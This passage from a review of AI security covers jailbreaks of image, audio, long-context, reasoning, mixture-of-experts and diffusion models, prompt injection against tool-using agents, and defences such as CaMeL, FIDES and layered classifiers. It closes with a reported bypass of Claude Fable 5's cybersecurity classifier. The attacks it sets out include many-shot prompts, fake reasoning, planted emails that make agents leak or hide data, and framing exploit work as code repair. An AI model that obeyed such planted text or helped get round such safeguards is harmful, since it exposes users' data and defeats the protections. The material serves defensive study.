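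Every model looks much safer against image attacks than against text attacks, and GPT-5.2 looks safer under image attacks than without them, probably because the image attacks were weak. Some of the text attacks revised their prompts over several turns based on the model's replies, while all the image attacks were static. Ma and colleagues left out image attacks that query the model because making the pictures is slow and the results are unstable. They still think it reasonable to expect GPT-5.2 to resist such attacks, but its score of 54% against text attacks, some of them adaptive, is a good reason to doubt that.

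### Speech

Models that take audio use one of two kinds of encoder. A continuous encoder turns each stretch of sound into a vector, much as an image encoder does with a picture. A discrete encoder turns the sound into a sequence of symbols from a fixed list, which the language model processes like extra words. With either kind, a spoken request may reach the language model in a form that its safety training never included, even if the model would refuse the same request in writing.

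*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 246 harmful requests, presented both in writing and in a synthetic voice. Without any attack, the models complied with 17.0% of the written requests and 21.5% of the spoken ones, so text safety training evidently carries over largely to speech. It protected much less against attacks designed for audio. The strongest of these refined each request over 30 rounds and succeeded 96.2% of the time on average.

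Peng and colleagues suggest that discrete encoders preserve text safety better. The evidence is weak, because the models also differ in size, age and training. Two of the models with discrete encoders, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, complied less often with spoken requests than with written ones, but Peng and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor understanding of speech rather than to preserved safety.

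An attacker can also vary how a request sounds. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, repeated spoken requests with different languages, accents, emotions, ages and speaking rates until one version worked. This is the audio equivalent of Best-of-N jailbreaking. They tested ten open models with two defences, an input classifier called VoiceShield and a prompt that tells the model to be careful:

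| Defence | Jailbreak read aloud | Varied voices | Average, including plain requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 45.8% | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 0.4% | 44.1% | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 7.3% | 9.8% | 6.4% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield nearly eliminated jailbreaks read aloud in an ordinary voice but had little effect on attacks that used varied voices, which suggests that it depends on how a request sounds as well as what it means. The defensive prompt worked against all the attacks, but it also led to the refusal of almost half of all harmless requests. None of the attacks was rewritten to beat the prompt, and adaptive attacks have broken similar prompts in text models.

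Other defences alter the audio to disrupt the attack. MP3 compression, for instance, discards detail that a listener won't miss but that a finely tuned attack may need. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports that its attack still succeeded more than 20% of the time after compression or a stronger kind of audio distortion. Two defences borrowed from text models, which add reminders or examples of refusals to the prompt, left the attack's success rate at 43% or more in nearly all cases when the attacker was strong. The closed models in *JALMBench* are GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Feng and colleagues tested only open ones, so neither study shows how well the voice features of late-2026 commercial models resist attacks.

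### Long prompts full of examples

Language models pick up patterns from their prompts, an ability called in-context learning. After a few questions and answers in a certain style, for example, a model answers the next question in the same style. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, uses this ability to get around safety training. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real harmful question. With enough examples, the model continues the pattern and answers it.

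*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) confirmed Anil and colleagues' main measurement on Llama 3.1 8B. If p is the probability that the model gives the harmful reply after n examples, then

$$-\log p\approx C\,n^{-a}$$

where C and a are constants for a given model and type of request. Suppose that a is 0.5 and that p is 1% after 16 examples. Four times as many examples halve −log p, so p rises to 10% after 64 examples, 32% after 256 and 56% after 1,024. The formula looks like the one for Best-of-N jailbreaking, but n counts examples inside a single message. A limit on the number of queries therefore does nothing against many-shot jailbreaking, whereas a limit on message length does.

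The attack depends on how much input a model can accept. Peng and colleagues tried a spoken version, with up to three examples, on audio models. Three examples took an average of 330 seconds to play, longer than many of the models could process at once, and the attack became less effective.

The attack worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, so *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* treats vulnerability to it as a general property of large models with long contexts. That is plausible, since developers can't remove in-context learning without making a model much less useful. But the result could also come from a gap in training that all four companies shared, as they would have if they had all trained on short conversations.

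It is unclear how well many-shot jailbreaking works now, because most measurements come from models of 2024 or earlier. Ma and colleagues found that invented conversation histories still got past some models in January 2026, but they didn't report how success varied with the number of examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has separate sections on prompt injection in coding, computer use and web browsing, but none on many-shot or image jailbreaks, though its general robustness tests may include them. An input classifier should easily detect the basic attack, because the prompt contains hundreds of openly harmful answers. An attacker could disguise the examples, but that would also make the pattern harder for the model to pick up.

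### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning is easier to study than images or speech because a tester can isolate its effect by keeping the model's weights the same and changing only how long it reasons. In the experiments described earlier, longer reasoning helped models follow a clear rule but made little difference when they had to judge what the rule covered. Wu and colleagues also tested attempts to extract the model's prompt. QwQ-32B resisted about 60% of them with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 80% with 16,000.

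Reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that this also holds for image attacks by an attacker who has the model's weights. If an altered image gives the language model false information about what it shows, further reasoning has no better information to work from.

A model's reasoning is also a new target for attackers. A model normally treats its reasoning as its own conclusions, so a sentence inserted there may influence it more than the same sentence in the user's message. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested this by inserting a harmful request into a model's reasoning while it worked on a harmless question. A model passed if it carried on with the original question or refused the new one. In each family of models, the smallest was the most robust. Larger models may be better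 at using whatever their reasoning contains, which usually helps them.

Only someone who controls how the model runs can insert text directly into its reasoning. Other attackers have to imitate that reasoning, for example in a web page the model reads. Training can apparently fix most of this weakness. GPT-5.6, which had trained on such imitations, resisted nearly all the ones in OpenAI's test, while GPT-5.1 resisted very few. Both models reason before they answer, so reasoning alone can't explain GPT-5.1's failures. However, the same automated attacker produced both the training and test attacks, and an attacker with a different style might do better.

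Longer reasoning barely hindered the attacker that Shilov and colleagues trained on GPT-5.6 Luna itself. Using an agent swarm, Kurakin and colleagues found that models are easier to attack when the attacker can read their reasoning.

### Routing among experts

In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the weights of every layer. A mixture-of-experts model splits some layers into many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A small router scores the experts and picks the top k. For a token with internal values x, the output of such a layer is

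$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top-}k(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is the weight that the router gives it. This lets developers build very large models that are cheap to run. *Large Language Lobotomy* (2026) gives the example of Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 32 such layers and picks two experts in each. A prompt of 25 tokens involves 1,600 choices of expert.

If refusals depended on a few "safety experts", the model would be fragile, because someone with the weights could switch those experts off and a user might find wording that leads the router to avoid them. Researchers look for safety experts by comparing the experts the router picks for harmful prompts that the model refuses with those it picks for harmless prompts that the model answers. But *Large Language Lobotomy* warns that if all the harmful prompts begin with the same words, researchers will mistake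 experts that process those words for experts that handle refusal.

A difference in topic can mislead in the same way. *RASET* (2026) separates topic from refusal using harmless coding and translation tasks. Adding a fixed opening that makes the model respond with a refusal hardly changed which experts the router picked, but switching from coding to translation changed them substantially, even with the same opening. The router therefore seems to respond to a prompt's topic, and an expert it often picks for harmful prompts may specialise in chemistry rather than safety. However, a refusal produced by a fixed opening on a harmless task may not involve the same processing as a real decision to refuse, and some experts' weights could matter more for refusal even if the router doesn't choose them for that reason.

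*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found another way that an analysis can suggest a model has safety experts when it may have none. In a model it labels OSS, a few experts appeared far more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Most of this difference disappeared once the count included all of the top k experts for each token. The study then tried to change how often models refused by adjusting their internal values. Adjustments chosen from the supposed safety experts worked significantly better than ones chosen at random in OSS, but not in any of the other models.

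Refusal therefore doesn't generally seem to depend on a few dedicated experts, though OSS may be a partial exception. These tests all compare prompts or experts within mixture-of-experts models. To tell whether the design itself makes a model less safe, a developer would have to give a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one the same safety training, then attack both. For models with public weights, the answer may matter little, because anyone who can switch off an expert can also remove refusals by further training, whatever the architecture.

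### Writing all the words in parallel

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, and each new token depends on those before it. A diffusion language model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks. At each step, it predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions, and leaves the rest blank. It repeats these steps, called denoising, until the reply is complete. The method can be fast, and it lets a user leave a gap anywhere in a text for the model to fill.

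Left-to-right models depend heavily on how a reply begins. Carlini and colleagues found that once a model had started with harmful words, it went on to write more of them without further help from the attacker. Ordinary chat systems offer some protection because users can't write the start of the model's reply. A diffusion model that fills gaps lacks this protection, because the user can supply parts of a reply and leave blanks between them, and the model has to find words that fit on both sides.

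*The Devil behind the mask* (2025) exploits this with prompts that mix text and blanks. These prompts consistently got past the safety training of several public diffusion models, across sets of harmful requests. In one example, the model refused an ordinary automated jailbreak but complied with the version containing blanks. The model had the same safety training in both cases, so a complete lack of it can't be the reason, but that training may have covered only refusals of complete requests, not of partly filled replies. As a first defence, the paper proposes also training the model to produce refusals during denoising.

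*Re-Mask and Redirect* (2026) exploits the fact that diffusion models usually treat a token as final once they have filled it in, so an early refusal shapes the rest of the reply. An attacker who can blank out the refusal tokens halfway through can push the reply in another direction. This requires access to the unfinished reply between denoising steps, which users of a closed model such as Google's Gemini Diffusion don't have. The paper recommends that developers check where each token came from throughout denoising. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) studies safety training across denoising steps as well as across positions in the text.

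It is too early to call diffusion models less safe than left-to-right ones. The models in *Re-Mask and Redirect* include LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which are small, public and of a much newer type than the chatbots people compare them with. A fair comparison would need two models with the same size, data and safety training that differ only in how they generate text. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) reports that diffusion models have a safety advantage, but also a failure specific to them.

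A company that runs a diffusion model on its own servers can block both attacks by removing blanks from users' messages and keeping unfinished replies private. Users could then no longer fill gaps in a text, which is one of the main reasons to use such a model. Anyone who downloads the weights can avoid both restrictions.

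## Agents that read untrusted content and use tools

A stranger who knows only a user's email address can try to take over an assistant that reads the user's mail.

### How one email takes over an assistant

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an everyday example. A user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to their manager. One email in the mailbox comes from an attacker and tells the assistant to send the top email to an outside address. An ordinary agent works through the request in a loop:

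1. The program that runs the agent gives the model one long text, made up of the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the tools.
2. The model asks for a call to the tool that reads email, and the program makes the call.
3. The program adds the emails to the end of the text, including the attacker's, and gives the longer text to the model.
4. The model asks for another call. It may send the summary to the manager, the top email to the attacker, or both.
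5. The program makes that call too, and the loop continues until the model writes a final answer.

Instructions and data mix in step 3. The program marks which passages came from a tool, but nothing forces the model to treat those passages as data. By step 5 it is too late to tell a call that serves the attacker from one that serves the user, because both use the same tool, with different addresses.

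An assistant that could only read email could at worst give a false summary. A tool for sending mail lets the attacker steal messages, and one for deleting mail lets them destroy messages. Tools can also be more dangerous in combination. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an attack on coding assistants in which a stranger posts an issue, such as a bug report, in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. The assistant has its user's access to both repositories, and it copies the private data into a public comment.

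The attacker's email stays in the agent's context for the rest of the task, so it can influence a tool call many steps later. An assistant that saves notes between sessions could save the planted instruction too. An attack can also spread to a second model, which may treat a message from the first model as a request from its own user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows an email agent in such a system receiving an injected instruction and sending private information to the attacker.

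### A contest with 272,000 attempts

The largest public measurement of these attacks comes from the 2025 contest whose scenarios OpenAI later recreated to test GPT-Red. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with AI companies and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent called tools in 18 of the scenarios, wrote software in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in 8.

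Each scenario starts partway through a task. The participant sees the conversation so far and can write only one passage, such as the body of an email or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, an attack succeeds only if the agent takes a specified harmful action and hides it from the user in its final reply. A program checks the action, and a model grades the reply.

In one scenario, the user asks an agent to summarise urgent emails, and the attacker controls a fake marketing message. If the attack succeeds, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

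Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded more often when agents called tools (4.8%) than when they operated a computer (3.1%) or wrote software (2.5%). General ability explained little of the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

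These figures are shares of attempts, including rough drafts. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios used in the two main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because a real attacker would rarely see the whole conversation. But this reasoning only considers the attacker's knowledge, and a more skilled or better-funded attacker could still achieve higher rates. The organisers also turned off reasoning for most models. Fake reasoning was the most successful style of attack, with a success rate of 4.3%, and it might work less well on a model that writes its own reasoning.

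After the contest, the researchers replayed its 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each other model. None of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B during the contest worked on Opus. One template, built on the claim that the agent is inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

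Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks transferred from the contest succeed against newer Gemini models and some Claude models. This may be partly because most of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed came from less robust models, and such attacks seldom work on stronger ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has kept running the contest with new attacks, most recently in August 2026, and has added a bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

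### What an attacker gains from several rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested models against attackers that can adapt. In each of its 21 scenarios, an attacking model writes a text, sees the defender's reply and whether the attack worked, and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. Three models each played both roles, with five contests for every scenario and pairing, or 945 in total.

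| Defender | Attack success in round 1 | Attack success by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% (25 of 315) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% (30 of 315) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% (53 of 315) |

These are revised figures. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds.

The rise alone doesn't show that the attackers learned anything. If each of fifteen independent tries had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 14% of the time, not far below Gemini's 16.8%. Jain and colleagues also revised the scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed gradually over several rounds, which makes a low first-round rate more likely.

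A separate experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence that the attacker learns from its earlier attempts. With a limit of 15 attempts per contest, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one without that history won none of 36. The success rate in the main experiment was still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more failures.

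Memory can also help the defender. In another experiment, attacks succeeded in 57.4% of contests against a defender that started fresh each round and in 31.5% against one that remembered the conversation. An attacker can avoid this by starting a new session for each attempt.

Models with similar average results can have opposite weaknesses. In a larger repeat of two scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed a password in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 3 of 60 for Gemini. But Gemini accepted a forged change to a reviewer's score in 26 of 60, and Opus never did. Adding an instruction to trust the original task over later additions reduced successful forgeries across the three models from 13 of 45 to none. The password leaked in 18 of 45 contests with or without the instruction.

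The models in the main experiment had no working tools. They wrote replies and decisions as text, which programs checked, so the results measure bad decisions and leaks, not completed actions.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

All these tests measure how often a model makes the wrong choice. Some developers assume that it sometimes will, and design the system to limit the harm.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an agent into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. For example, the privileged model can have the system display "email summary 1" without reading the summary.

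Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, adds a fixed plan and a record of where data came from. It works in five steps, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues describe in *CaMeLoT* (2026):

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program with no language model in it, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
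3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. These tags are called capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool checks the tags and allows or blocks the call.

For the Project X request, the plan would fetch the emails, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the summary to the manager. Even if the attacker's email completely fools the quarantined model, that model can't send anything, and its output goes into the variable that holds the summary. The plan has no line that sends the top email to an outside address, and the attacker can't add one because the privileged model finished the plan before the interpreter opened any email.

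The outcome is different if the plan takes an address from an email. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. An attacker can make the quarantined model return another address without changing the plan. The two-model design alone would send the reminder to the attacker. In CaMeL, the tag shows that the address came from an email, so a policy can block the call or ask the user to approve it.

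| Aim of the planted text | Ordinary agent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Send the top email to the attacker | The agent may send it. | The plan has no such step, so it can't happen. |
| Replace an address that the plan takes from an email | The agent may use the new address. | A policy can block the call, if someone has written one. |
| Make the summary false or leave something out | The user or manager may get a bad summary. | The same can happen. |

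CaMeL checks each policy only when the plan reaches the relevant call. A plan might analyse a security alert at length and then fail at the last step because it didn't include a request for permission to disconnect a computer. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks such policies before the plan runs and gives the privileged model feedback on what to fix. It can reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

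### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, a long-established method in computer security that labels data and restricts where it can go. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, uses the same method but lets the planning model choose its steps one at a time. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it.

Anything derived from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. A single untrusted source makes the result untrusted, and only people who could read all the sources may read the result. FIDES can then enforce two rules before a tool call. Text from an untrusted source must not influence the choice of a consequential action. And if a message draws on sources x₁, x₂ and so on, then

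$$\text{recipients}\subseteq \text{readers}(x_1)\cap\text{readers}(x_2)\cap\cdots$$

The second rule also prevents accidents. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't send a reply to Marco without approval.

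If the planning model read the attacker's email, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. In the Project X example, the planning model can call a quarantined model to summarise the text and then send the summary, without reading the text or the summary itself.

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from untrusted content. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar entry only if an email requests a meeting, the planning model has to know whether the email does. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and show the planning model that answer. An attacker might make the answer wrong, but can't fit an instruction into it.

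Costa and colleagues prove that their method can prevent direct flows of secret data to places an attacker can see. The proof doesn't cover what an attacker can infer from the agent's choice of tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how a similar gap could leak a secret number from a CaMeL plan. If the plan contacts a website once for each unit of the number, anyone who can read the site's log can find the number by counting the visits.

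### How many tasks still get done

Both systems were tested on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals across four settings, and testers can pair each user task with any attacker goal in the same setting. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is answering Slack messages when it reads one containing an instruction to make a bank payment.

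With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the planted instructions. FIDES carried out 21 without its rules and none with them. It carried out none partly because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every kind of field that any AgentDojo attack uses, whereas a company would have to decide what to distrust before it saw the attacks.

Security came at a large cost in completed tasks:

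| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four settings, completion fell from 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES. That drop seems too large to call a "modest loss", as Costa and colleagues do. Hiding text in variables still helped, since completion was only 42% for an ordinary agent with the same rules.

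Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. But better models won't recover all of the loss. In many banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks the resulting payment because untrusted text has influenced it, and its rules can't distinguish a payment the user wanted from an attack.

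CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks, according to Tallam and Miller. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested newer, mostly small models with CaMeL and with DRIFT, another defence built into the system. Completion rates ranged from 26% to 67% across the combinations, and attacks mostly succeeded less than 3% of the time.

AgentDojo tasks are also easier to plan than many real tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CaMeL plan has about five tool calls for AgentDojo, compared with 41 for an agent that operates a computer. The privileged model has no access to the screen, so its plan has to cover every window that might appear. Roughly half the steps it writes are fallbacks that never run.

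Foerster and colleagues report that agents kept up to 57% of their performance with this protection. For that figure, a task counted as a success if any of five separate plans worked. With a single plan, the protected version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28% of the tasks. CaMeL used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and FIDES used about 30 times as many because it sends the whole history to the planning model at every step.

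### Attacks that leave the plan alone

Fixing the plan protects the order of the steps but not the information they use. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested planted text that supplies false data instead of instructions. CaMeL's normal mode, which tracks data and applies policies, let 23.1% of these attacks succeed on GPT-5.2. Its strict mode, which also tracks cases where untrusted data determines which branch of the plan runs, stopped all of them. According to the same paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

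Agents that operate a computer are harder to protect with policies. A rule for sending email can check the recipient, but a click specifies only a position on the screen, and the same click could close a window or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated an attack they call branch steering by putting a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan already included dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

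One defence against the attack compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and another used a second vision model to check the first. The code check caught the fake notice in simple advertisements but missed it in more flexible ones. The second model had trouble telling fake notices from real ones without also blocking ordinary tasks. An image with altered pixels got past both defences.

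Agents that type commands into a terminal raise a similar problem, because one command can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's main idea and another defence, Progent, to such agents and tested each on five models. In nine of ten comparisons, the researchers couldn't distinguish the attack success rate from the rate with no defence. Progent also reduced completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which they measured this. Both defences were simplified versions, and the researchers don't extend the result to the full systems.

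CaMeL can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Its guarantee depends on the privileged model reading only trusted requests. In the example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), an email agent's privileged model reads the injected instruction, so the attacker can change the plan.

### Who writes the rules

Someone has to decide which sources to trust and what each tool may do with their data. *Only What You've Signed up For* reports no successful attacks on its own system at any query budget, but the test used a perfect policy for every task. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. A cautious policy can require the user's approval in unclear cases, but Willison worries that people who see too many requests will approve them all without reading them.

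Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack in which instructions in a public bug report direct an agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents in a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but the contents carry a "private" label, so the system blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

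Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental support to GitHub's Copilot command-line tool and to the server that connects agents to GitHub. The server labels text from public repositories as untrusted and text from private ones as trusted. This is convenient, but if an attacker got text into a private repository, the server would label it as trusted.

Developers have to turn these features on, and the Copilot tool doesn't yet apply policies to every GitHub tool. In Agent Framework, any data source that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. Microsoft is asking users whether to make untrusted the default, which would be safer but block more legitimate work.

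## Layered safeguards in deployment and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Attackers have found ways past most of the defences described above, so companies that sell access to powerful models use several at once. This approach, called defence in depth, helps less when an attack that beats one layer also tends to beat the others.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that a system has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

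$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1=0.1\%$$

Layers seldom fail independently. A harmful request that looks like ordinary work can mislead both a classifier and the model behind it, and two classifiers trained on the same examples may have the same gaps. If an attack that passes one layer passes each later one half the time, the share is

$$0.1\times 0.5\times 0.5=2.5\%$$

That is 25 times as many attacks, yet each layer tested alone could let through the same 10% in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to run the same attacks against every layer and count how many get past all of them. A developer adding layers that overlap this much would need eight layers in total to let through less than 0.1% of attacks.

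The difference matters more when an attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

| Attempts | Layers fail independently | Layers fail together half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 22% |
| 100 | 10% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost certain |

A company can limit the number of attempts by monitoring users as well as messages. If it closes an account after ten blocked attempts, the attacker has a 1% or a 22% chance of succeeding before then. An attacker with ten accounts that the company can't link gets 100 attempts.

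Feedback also helps the attacker. Suppose the attacker can see which layer blocked a request, and can adjust the attack to beat that layer without making it fail against the others. Beating each of three independent layers then takes about ten attempts, so the attacker needs about 30 attempts in total instead of 1,000.

### The safeguards around Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend networks and run important infrastructure. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model, so the public version needed strong safeguards.

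Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead, and the user got a notice. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The notice helps honest users, but it also lets an attacker tell whether a classifier blocked the request or the model refused it.

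Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Its staff can use the records to study new jailbreaks and find attacks spread across many requests.

Rerouting blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes a strict classifier easier to justify. Under the blocking rule in the section on classifiers, a developer compares c, the loss from wrongly refusing a request, with h, the harm from answering a dangerous one. A biologist who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 loses less than one who gets no answer, so c falls. If c falls to a tenth of its value and h stays the same, the developer can block requests when the evidence of a harmful user is only a tenth as strong. But h falls too, because the attacker also gets the Opus answer, and the block prevents only the extra harm that Fable's answer could have enabled. Rerouting therefore works best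 when the older model is much weaker in the dangerous subject and nearly as good at everything else.

In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk ones, such as penetration testing, in which professionals break into a system with its owner's permission. They should allow benign uses, such as debugging. Anthropic also blocks a large fraction of the fourth group, low-risk work such as finding flaws that other models can also find. It calls these extra blocks a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier should reach tasks that are probably harmless.

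### Making jailbreaks narrow or expensive

Anthropic does not expect to stop every jailbreak, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says it wants each one to be either narrow or very expensive to produce. A serious cyberattack has many steps, and a narrow jailbreak helps with only a few of them. A universal jailbreak could help with most of them, but finding one should take so long that Anthropic notices and responds before anyone can use it widely.

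This strategy has limits. Once an attacker has found a universal jailbreak, anyone who learns of it can use it with little effort. The difficulty of finding one mainly gives Anthropic time, which is useful only if its staff detect the jailbreak quickly and can fix it. Automated attackers are also making the search easier. Even a narrow jailbreak could do great harm if it exposed just one unknown flaw in software that millions of computers run.

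The evidence at launch was encouraging but incomplete. In a bug bounty, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another partner found that Fable complied with none of its harmful cybersecurity requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, but that test used only static attacks in a single message.

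### From release to suspension and back

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity classifiers. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes what they did. Its author, Katie Moussouris, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. She runs the company, which helps organisations handle reports of software flaws.

The researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, but it repaired the code when asked, which required finding the flaws. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

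The finding reached the White House partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as Kahn reports in *‘Fix this code’* (2026). On 12 June, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

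On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked for a delay, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

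Fable returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier blocks requests disguised in other ways. Anthropic adds that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

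Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models.

### The government's concern and the objections

The directive gave no details of the security concern. According to reports cited in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials concluded that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable within days, foreign adversaries could too. The worry was reasonable because Anthropic had kept models of this class from the public until it thought its safeguards were strong enough, and a bypass in the first week was a reason to doubt those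 safeguards.

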